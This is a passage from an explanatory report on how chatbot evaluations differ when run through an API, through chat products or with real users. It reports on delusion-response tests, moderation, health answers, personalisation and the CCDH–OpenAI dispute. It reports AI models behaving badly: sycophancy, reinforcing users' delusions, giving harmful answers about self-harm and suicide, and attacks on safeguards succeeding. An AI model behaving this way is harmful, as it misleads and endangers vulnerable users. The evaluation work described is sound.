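ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API, with 1.7 times as much negative behaviour as in the chat product and almost no suggestions to seek help. That difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. ChatGPT-5 looks slightly worse in the chat product, but the difference in negative behaviour is well within the error. Kirgis and colleagues call this an inverted trend, but the evidence for an inversion is weak.

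The gap for ChatGPT-4o was largest early in the conversation and had closed by about turn 15, possibly because the product's hidden instructions have less influence as the conversation gets longer. A short test could therefore overestimate how much safer the product is for someone who talks to it for hours.

The two graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the positive and negative totals. For harmful advice the correlation was only 0.09, so the results for that behaviour alone mean very little. The main pattern held when GPT-5 did the grading instead.

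Kirgis and colleagues used the API model names that OpenAI provides to match the chat product, but they don't report a temperature. They also sent their requests through OpenRouter, which may have added other differences. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter after finding that its ratings differed by up to 10 points from those of the companies' own APIs.

### Sensitive statements and health questions

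Products might also filter sensitive topics more heavily. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 100 statements about subjects such as religion, politics and hate speech to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, using the default temperature and top-p in the API. They conclude that the products consistently moderate more, meaning that they refuse, warn or hold back information more often. The size of the effect depends almost entirely on who judged it:

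| Judge | Gemini: product more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: product more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of the researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The two researchers saw a difference in 14 of 200 comparisons and judged the product to be more moderated in nine of them. If the API and the product were equally likely to be judged more moderated, a split at least that uneven would happen about 42% of the time. A separate classifier, which assessed each reply individually, marked 89% of Gemini's API replies as moderated, compared with 78% of its product replies. For ChatGPT, it marked 26% of API replies and 86% of product replies as moderated.

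Each statement also got only one reply from each route. Larsen found that repeated answers to the same sensitive prompt often differ in how far they comply, so some of these differences would also have appeared between two API runs.

In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 50 health questions three times each through the API and the chat product. They compared the differences between API and product replies with the differences between repeated replies from the same route. They left the API's system prompt empty and its temperature at the default, but matched reasoning and web search to the product, so GPT-5.4 ran with high reasoning effort and web search on. For GPT-5.3, the medical concepts mentioned in two replies overlapped by 65% when both came from the same route and by 62% when one came from the API and the other from the product. For GPT-5.4 the figures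 were 62% and 59%, so for both models the medical content depended only slightly on the route.

The style of the replies depended on it much more, and often in opposite directions for the two models:

| Feature of the reply | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, product | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length in words | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 8.9 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
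| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Invites the user to continue | 70.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 67.3% |

A researcher studying whether patients understand a chatbot's advice would find GPT-5.3's replies easier to read in the chat product than through the API, but GPT-5.4's replies harder. When GPT-5.4 searched the web, two replies from the API, or two from the chat product, shared only 17% to 18% of the pages they cited. When one reply came from each, they shared 11%.

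### Psychological questionnaires

Fedorinina and colleagues gave 22 models 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian through the API, at the default temperature and at 0, 0.1 or 1 where the model accepted them. They compared seven of the models with their chat products. The API versions scored lower on hostility and aggression, which surprised the researchers, who had expected stronger safeguards in the products.

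This is the weakest of the comparisons because several things changed at once. The product answers came from 15 volunteers, who used their own accounts in apps with memory functions. Through the API, the model had to give the first answer that came to mind, whereas in the product it had to give an accurate answer that matched its "state". Either the accounts or the instructions could affect answers to a questionnaire about hostility.

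The researchers also report a correlation of 0.63 between the volunteers' own questionnaire scores and those of their chatbots, and suggest that the models adapt to their users. Some of this correlation would appear even without adaptation if people and models both tend to score high on some scales and low on others. Comparing each chatbot's scores with other people's as well as its own user's would show how much the models adapt.

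### Updates that nobody announces

A company can change a model's behaviour without renaming the model, and the change may affect only the API or only the chat product. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results with Spiral-Bench benchmark results published in August for the same 14 opening messages. ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but far more positive than negative in October. GPT-5 graded both sets. A different team produced the August conversations, so a difference in method could have contributed to this shift, but ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests.

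OpenAI describes gpt-5-chat-latest as pointing to whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind that name can change. An evaluator who needs to repeat an API test should use a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, if one is available.

Scarso and colleagues observed a change in Grok 4's chat product while its API stayed the same. In late October 2025, the chat product's ratings of the pseudo-scientific claim ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. About two weeks later, its ratings were all close to 71. The API average was 24.8 both times. On 7 November, between the two tests, Elon Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of the change.

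Rerunning only the API test would have revealed the change in ChatGPT-5 and missed the one in Grok. Anyone who relies on a comparison between the API and the chat product therefore needs to repeat a small part of it through both from time to time. Wang and colleagues sent each question through both at the same moment, which stops an update from creating a false gap, but the result may not hold after the next update.

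### Where the studies agree

| Study | What it measured | API temperature | Direction of the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy, bias and sycophancy | Probably the default | API usually better |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Response to delusional users | Not given | API much worse for ChatGPT-4o, unclear for ChatGPT-5 |
| Scarso and colleagues | Credibility given to pseudo-science | 0 | Varies by model and date |
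| Lipphardt and colleagues | Moderation of sensitive topics | Default | Product more moderated according to AI judges, little difference according to people |
| Pu and colleagues | Style and content of health answers | Default | Style differences reverse between model versions |
| Fedorinina and colleagues | Questionnaire scores | Default, 0, 0.1 and 1 | API less hostile |

The most consistent result is that the API was more accurate than the chat product in all seven systems Wang and colleagues tested. This result comes from one study, and other groups need to repeat it on newer models and on tasks with longer answers.

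The safety results are mixed. ChatGPT-4o was safer in the chat product than through the API, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more sycophantic in the product. The studies also define sycophancy differently. Kirgis and colleagues counted open praise and found almost no difference between the API and the product for ChatGPT-5, while Wang and colleagues counted siding with both versions of a dispute and found a difference for most systems.

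Subtracting 3.4 points from an API score is therefore an unreliable way to estimate a product's score. On AITA alone, the right correction would have ranged from subtracting 28 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to adding 3 for GPT 5.3 Instant.

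## Choosing between API tests, product tests and tests with real users

An evaluator who wants to make a claim about a chat product has to test the product or recruit people who use it. Even a product test can miss the effects of the saved memories, custom instructions and old conversations in many people's accounts. Wang and colleagues, for example, switched memory off. A 2025 field study suggests that this stored information can change the answers a great deal.

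### What 800 people saw in their own accounts

For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (2025), Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Each person logged in to their own account, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers back into the survey. The researchers sent the same prompts through the API to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at a temperature of 1.

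Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or credit cards. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, 93% of the API answers included Tesla, compared with 35% of the answers in users' accounts. The figures for Patagonia were 91% and 37%.

The researchers compared the variety of 100 answers from each source by counting the different recommendations, measuring how often the answers included the five most popular ones, and calculating the entropy, which is higher when the recommendations are spread more evenly. The entropy would be 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5) if all 100 answers listed the same five companies, and 6.21 if all 500 recommendations were different. Users' answers were more varied than the API's on all nine prompts by all three measures.

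Sampling at T = 1 did not reproduce the variety that users saw, probably because every API call contained the same text and therefore drew from the same probabilities. In a personal account, the model may also receive facts about the user, which change those probabilities.

Raising the API temperature until the totals matched would not fix this. Suppose a product always recommends Tesla to half its users and never to the other half. An evaluator might find a temperature at which the API recommends Tesla in half of its answers. The totals would match, but a user who asked the product twice would get the same advice on Tesla both times, while two API answers would agree on it only half the time. The higher temperature would also add companies that the model gives a low probability for any user, rather than companies that suit a particular user.

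The other four prompts came from established tests, two from MMLU and two from ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. On one MMLU question, users received all four possible answers, including some that never came up through the API. The researchers had picked these four questions because the API's answers to them already varied, so the results can't be used to estimate how much personal accounts affect accuracy on a whole test.

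The study can't show how much of the difference came from memory, because the products also had hidden instructions and possibly different decoding settings, and no comparison group used the product with an empty account. In the full survey, included in the preprint *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, ChatGPT users were told to turn memory on and invited to fill in their custom instructions, so some accounts may have been more personalised than usual.

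It was also hard to retain participants and check what they had done. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, only 800 finished, and some of the others said they hadn't wanted to log in or create an account. The researchers checked 50 of the conversation links that ChatGPT users supplied. Of these, 15 didn't work and 3 led to a different question. In 4 of the remaining 32, the participant had asked the question in an existing conversation instead of a new one. These problems are too small to explain a fall from 93% to 35%, but they would matter when measuring a gap of 3 percentage points.

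### Simulated users

Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried to imitate personal accounts through the API by placing extra text before each question. They did this in three ways:

- a random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, with more than four turns
- a WildChat conversation chosen from about 478,000 because it was close in meaning to the question
- a short profile of an invented user, such as a mayor working on village health services, followed by five sentences such as "I have eight grandchildren"

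The profiles generally produced the most variety, often more than the real accounts. But profiles can produce as much variety as real accounts and still produce different answers. The researchers paired the two parts of each profile at random, so a profile could describe a serving mayor who is also retired. Before using simulated users to estimate how often a product recommends Tesla, an evaluator should check that they produce a rate of roughly 35%, as real accounts did.

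The researchers ran a full test of 514 MMLU questions through the API ten times at T = 0 and ten times at T = 1. They then simulated users by running the test with ten different histories and ten different profiles. Scores varied more across the simulated users than across repeated API runs at either temperature. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any ordinary API run.

This result is suggestive, but a random history comes from a stranger's conversation on an unrelated topic, which may lower accuracy in a way that a person's own memories don't. The researchers go too far in saying that the variation is large enough to "completely reorder" model rankings. They compare the range across ten simulated users with the 3.7 points separating first and fifth place on a leaderboard. A leaderboard ranks models by their average scores, so personalisation would change the order only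 if it hurt some models more than others. The fall in Gemini's scores is a reason to investigate whether it does.

With the ten histories, GPT-4o mini answered 23% of the questions in at least one way that it hadn't in ten ordinary runs at T = 1. With the profiles, the figure was 13%. Some of these new answers would have appeared by chance, without any history or profile. An answer with a 7% probability on each run has about a 25% chance of being absent from one batch of ten and present in the next. A second batch of ten ordinary runs would have shown how many new answers to expect by chance.

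### When people write their own prompts

The participants in the field study pasted in prompts that researchers had written. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) let people write their own. Participants were given 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement and a chat window connected to GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, with a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer. The models also answered the questions alone, 50 times each. The temperature was 0.7 in both cases, so it can't explain any difference between the results with and without users.

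When the models had to answer with a single letter, their accuracy without users differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the models reply freely reduced this difference to 10 points. With free replies, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone. The lead was 9 points when people used the models, or 5 if people first tried each question without help.

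Chang and colleagues found that people left out details that the full question contained, which hurt the stronger model. People also sometimes noticed the models' mistakes, and Llama made more of them. An evaluator who wants to know whether people will end up with the right answer therefore needs to test with people, even if every setting matches the product's.

### The three routes compared

| | API | Chat product with test accounts | Real users |
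| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control over settings | Prompt, instructions and tools; temperature on some models | Model, memory and some tools, but not temperature | Little, and some people won't follow instructions |
| Repeatability | Best, especially with a dated snapshot | Lost when the company updates the product | Lowest, because both accounts and products change |
| Cost and speed | Often a few cents an answer, with many requests at once | About 50 answers an hour at Wang and colleagues' pace | Pay and recruitment, for perhaps a dozen answers per person |
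| Known model version | Yes, if the company offers dated snapshots | Usually only a product name | A product name, and people may have different plans |
| Closeness to use | High for software built on the API, lower for chat products | High for someone with a new account | Highest, if people also write their own prompts |
| Finding a cause | Easiest, by changing one thing at a time | Limited to what the menus can change | Difficult without comparison groups |
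| Terms and privacy | Allows scripts and needs no personal data | Terms of service may forbid automation | Needs consent and careful handling of personal data |

The privacy problem is serious because a person's memories may be what explains an unusual answer. Wang, Ho and Koyejo offered ChatGPT users 40 cents to paste in their saved memories and let them leave the box blank. Publishing results by question, without these texts, gives readers less to check but protects the participants.

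A useful compromise is a chat window built on the API, like the one in ChatBench, which lets researchers choose the model and temperature while real people write the messages. It still leaves out the product's hidden instructions, filters and memory.

### Matching the route to the purpose

API tests are well suited to comparing two versions of a model, because dated snapshots keep everything else about the test the same and the ten or so answers per item needed to detect a small difference are cheap to collect. The result may not carry over to the app. On WinoGrande, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points in the chat products. A person choosing between the two in the app would need the chat product comparison.

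Estimating what consumers are told requires testing the product itself, and for recommendations it also requires realistic accounts. A shop that wants to know how often ChatGPT recommends it would learn little from API calls without user histories. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports on a test in which the API cited the same websites as ChatGPT more often than it cited the same pages. The API may therefore be good enough for studying which news outlets a chatbot relies on, but not whether it sends people to a particular article.

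For an audit of a harm, the best plan is usually to search through the API and then confirm in the product. Finding rare harmful answers takes thousands of samples, which is impractical in the product at 50 answers an hour. Once the API search has found some prompts that produce harmful answers, the evaluator can send them to the product many times. One saved conversation is enough to show that the product can give a dangerous answer, but estimating how often it does so requires repeated answers to prompts chosen without regard to the result. Asking volunteers in distress to take part would be unethical, so simulated users are more appropriate here.

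A company that builds its own application on the API should test that application, with its own instructions, documents and settings. Results from the ChatGPT or Claude apps are mostly irrelevant, and they could be falsely reassuring if those apps have safeguards that the API lacks.

Evidence for a court or regulator should come from tests of whatever the law covers. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested chatbots against the types of harm listed in Canada's Bill C-34, which would regulate consumer chatbots. Their attacks succeeded 62% of the time against ChatGPT's API and 38% of the time against its app. But the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they tested through the API, and sometimes a stronger one. As they acknowledge, the gap could come from the app's safeguards, the different models or both.

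A regulator who wants to know how well the app resisted those attacks can use the 38% figure, whatever the cause. But the comparison does not prove a company's claim that its safeguards prevent a certain share of harmful answers. It also does not show that apps are safer in general, since the same attacks succeeded 67% of the time in Gemini's app and 62% through its API.

### OpenAI's reply to an API test

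In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published the report *The Illusion of AI Safety*. Its researchers had sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-5 and to the older GPT-4o. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that CCDH judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%), and that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation 99% of the time and GPT-4o 9% of the time.

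According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that CCDH had used the API, not the chatbot, which supposedly has more safeguards. OpenAI also objected that the study didn't reflect changes to ChatGPT in early October, including an updated GPT-5 model, automatic routing to safer models and parental controls.

Both objections have some support. In September, the head of ChatGPT described a new system that could switch to a different model for a single message on a sensitive topic (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A test that names its model in an API request would not include that switch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the model update to 3 October and states that it reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The access route also mattered in tests by Kirgis and colleagues, where ChatGPT-4o directed users to outside help about 40 times as often in the chat product as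 through the API.

But for ChatGPT-5, the newer model that CCDH criticised, Kirgis and colleagues didn't find clearly less harmful behaviour in the product than through the API. CCDH also had evidence from the product itself. Its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes using an account for a 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT-5. After two weeks OpenAI had responded to one report. Those 20 answers show that the product could give harmful answers, but not how often it did. The API result also matters because other companies build apps on the API, and their users don't get ChatGPT's safeguards.

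CCDH's comparison of the two models is weaker than its headline suggests. With 120 answers from each model, the 9-point difference has a standard error of 6.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 22 points. Pairing the answers by prompt might narrow this interval. The difference in follow-up invitations is far too large to be due to chance, but such invitations are a feature of style that can depend heavily on how the model is accessed, as Pu and colleagues found with health questions.

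A follow-up test could settle most of this. It would send the same 120 prompts, five times each, to the following:

1. the API snapshot that CCDH used, if it is still available
2. the API model that corresponds most closely to the current ChatGPT
3. ChatGPT with a new adult account
4. ChatGPT with a new account for a 13-year-old

The same people would mark all the answers without knowing where each came from. A large drop in harmful answers between the first and second would support OpenAI's point about the update, while a large drop between the second and third would support its point about the API. A 65–80% improvement on CCDH's measure would reduce the 63 harmful answers to between 13 and 22. Testing each ChatGPT account would take 12 hours at Wang and colleagues' pace. The testers should also record which model gave each answer, because of the routing, and repeat some prompts late in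 a long conversation.

Such a test can't show what ChatGPT would have said in September 2025, because that version of the product is gone. CCDH could have avoided the problem by sending even 50 of the prompts to ChatGPT in the same week. It had also used the API for scale in an earlier report, summarised in Commbox's *Fake friend*, in which 638 of 1,200 API responses were harmful.

Product tests can also be disputed, but on different grounds than API tests. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT's teen mode. Its testers linked teenagers' accounts to parents' accounts to check whether ChatGPT would alert parents to dangerous conversations. They received two alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent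 Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. An API test could not have examined these alerts. A dispute over whether the accounts were linked correctly is also much easier to resolve than one over whether API results apply to the product, for example by comparing OpenAI's logs with the testers'.

The difference could soon matter in court. In November 2026, CCDH said its Fake Friend research was helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026). OpenAI could answer the 638 API responses as it answered the later study, but it would find saved conversations from ChatGPT accounts harder to dismiss.

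### Combining the API and the product

Most evaluators can afford a large API test and a small product test. Suppose a test has 400 items and the evaluator collects five API answers to each. The 2,000 answers cost about $160 at 8 cents each. Collecting 2,000 answers from the product would take at least 40 hours at 150 queries every three hours. The evaluator therefore asks the product only some of the items:

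1. Choose m of the 400 items at random.
2. Send each one to the product K times, during the same days as the API test, and mark all the answers the same way.
3. For each item, subtract the product's average mark from the API's average mark.
4. The average of these m differences estimates the gap. Its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √m.

To see what this can detect, suppose a chat product runs model A from the earlier examples, which averages 70% through the API. The product's hidden instructions lower the model's success probability by 0.2 on a fifth of the items, spread evenly over easy and hard ones, and don't affect the rest. The product therefore averages 66%, a true gap of 4 points.

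The variance of one item's difference has three parts. The gap itself has a variance between items of 0.2 × 0.2² − 0.04² = 0.0064. Randomness in the API's answers adds 0.165/5 = 0.033, and randomness in the product's answers adds 0.173/K. With K = 5 the total is 0.074, so the standard error for 100 items is √(0.074/100), or 2.7 points.

| Items in the product | Answers to each | Hours | Standard error of the gap (points) | Chance of detecting the 4-point gap |
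| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 1 | 3 | 3.8 | 18% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 2.7 | 31% |
| 400 | 1 | 8 | 2.3 | 41% |
| 400 | 5 | 40 | 1.4 | 84% |

A small subset will reveal only large gaps. Three hours would almost certainly be enough to detect the 28-point gap that Wang and colleagues found for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AITA, but detecting a 4-point gap takes nearly the full 40 hours.

In a product test, as in an API test, asking all 400 items once is better than asking 100 of them five times. It also takes two hours less, and that time could be used to ask 100 of the items again to estimate the product's test-retest agreement.

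The evaluator can also use the gap to estimate the product's score on the full test. Suppose the 100 chosen items happen to be easy, and the API scores 72% on them while the product scores 68%. The API scored 70% on all 400 items, so subtracting the 4-point gap gives an estimate of 66% for the product. This corrects for the easy subset but adds the randomness of the API's answers. The standard error falls only from 2.9 points to 2.8, so the API answers are much more useful for explaining the product's score than for making the estimate more precise.

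Choosing the subset after looking at the API results would create a false gap between the API and the product. Model A would get about 127 of the 400 items right all five times. If the evaluator sent only those items to the product, the API's existing score on them would be 100%, but new answers from the same API would be right only 88% of the time. The evaluator would report a 12-point gap even if the product and the API were identical.

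The API test should also use sampling at the model's default settings. Model A scores 75% with greedy decoding, so comparing that with the product's 66% would more than double the apparent gap. If the product scores lower in a fair comparison, the evaluator can add likely causes to the API test one at a time, such as a long system prompt, web search or a simulated history. If one reproduces the drop on the same items, it is a plausible explanation, though not proof of what the company does.

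None of this covers personalised answers. To test those, the evaluator could ask volunteers to paste a few of the questions into their own accounts. With one answer from each of 100 people, an estimate such as 35% has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 93%.

### What to report

Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmark reports state how the testers reached the model. A reader needs that and several other details to judge whether a result applies to them:

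- Access route: the API and the service that handled the requests, the app or website and the subscription plan, or participants' own accounts.
- Model: the dated snapshot, or the name that the product displayed if there is nothing more exact.
- Dates: the first and last day of testing, for each route separately.
- Decoding settings: temperature, top-p, top-k, seed, reasoning effort and length limit. For each one, state whether the model used it, ignored it or rejected it. For a chat product, most of these will be "unknown".
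- Answers per item: how many, whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best of several, and the standard error.
- System prompt: the full text, "none", or "hidden" for a chat product.
- Tools: which ones were available, and how often the model used them.
- Memory: whether it was on, and what the account or the simulated history contained.
- Population: which prompts, languages and users the claim covers, and how the testers chose them.

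The last item does the most to prevent overclaiming. MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) summarises CCDH's findings as showing that GPT-5 "produces significantly more harmful responses when integrated into ChatGPT" than GPT-4o. This turns an API result into a claim about the product, and 120 answers per model cannot support the word "significantly".

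An accurate version, with the other details listed alongside, would be: "Before ChatGPT's update of 3 October 2025, our researchers tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's API with 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of GPT-4o's. The difference of 9 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points. This test did not measure how often people using ChatGPT receive harmful answers."
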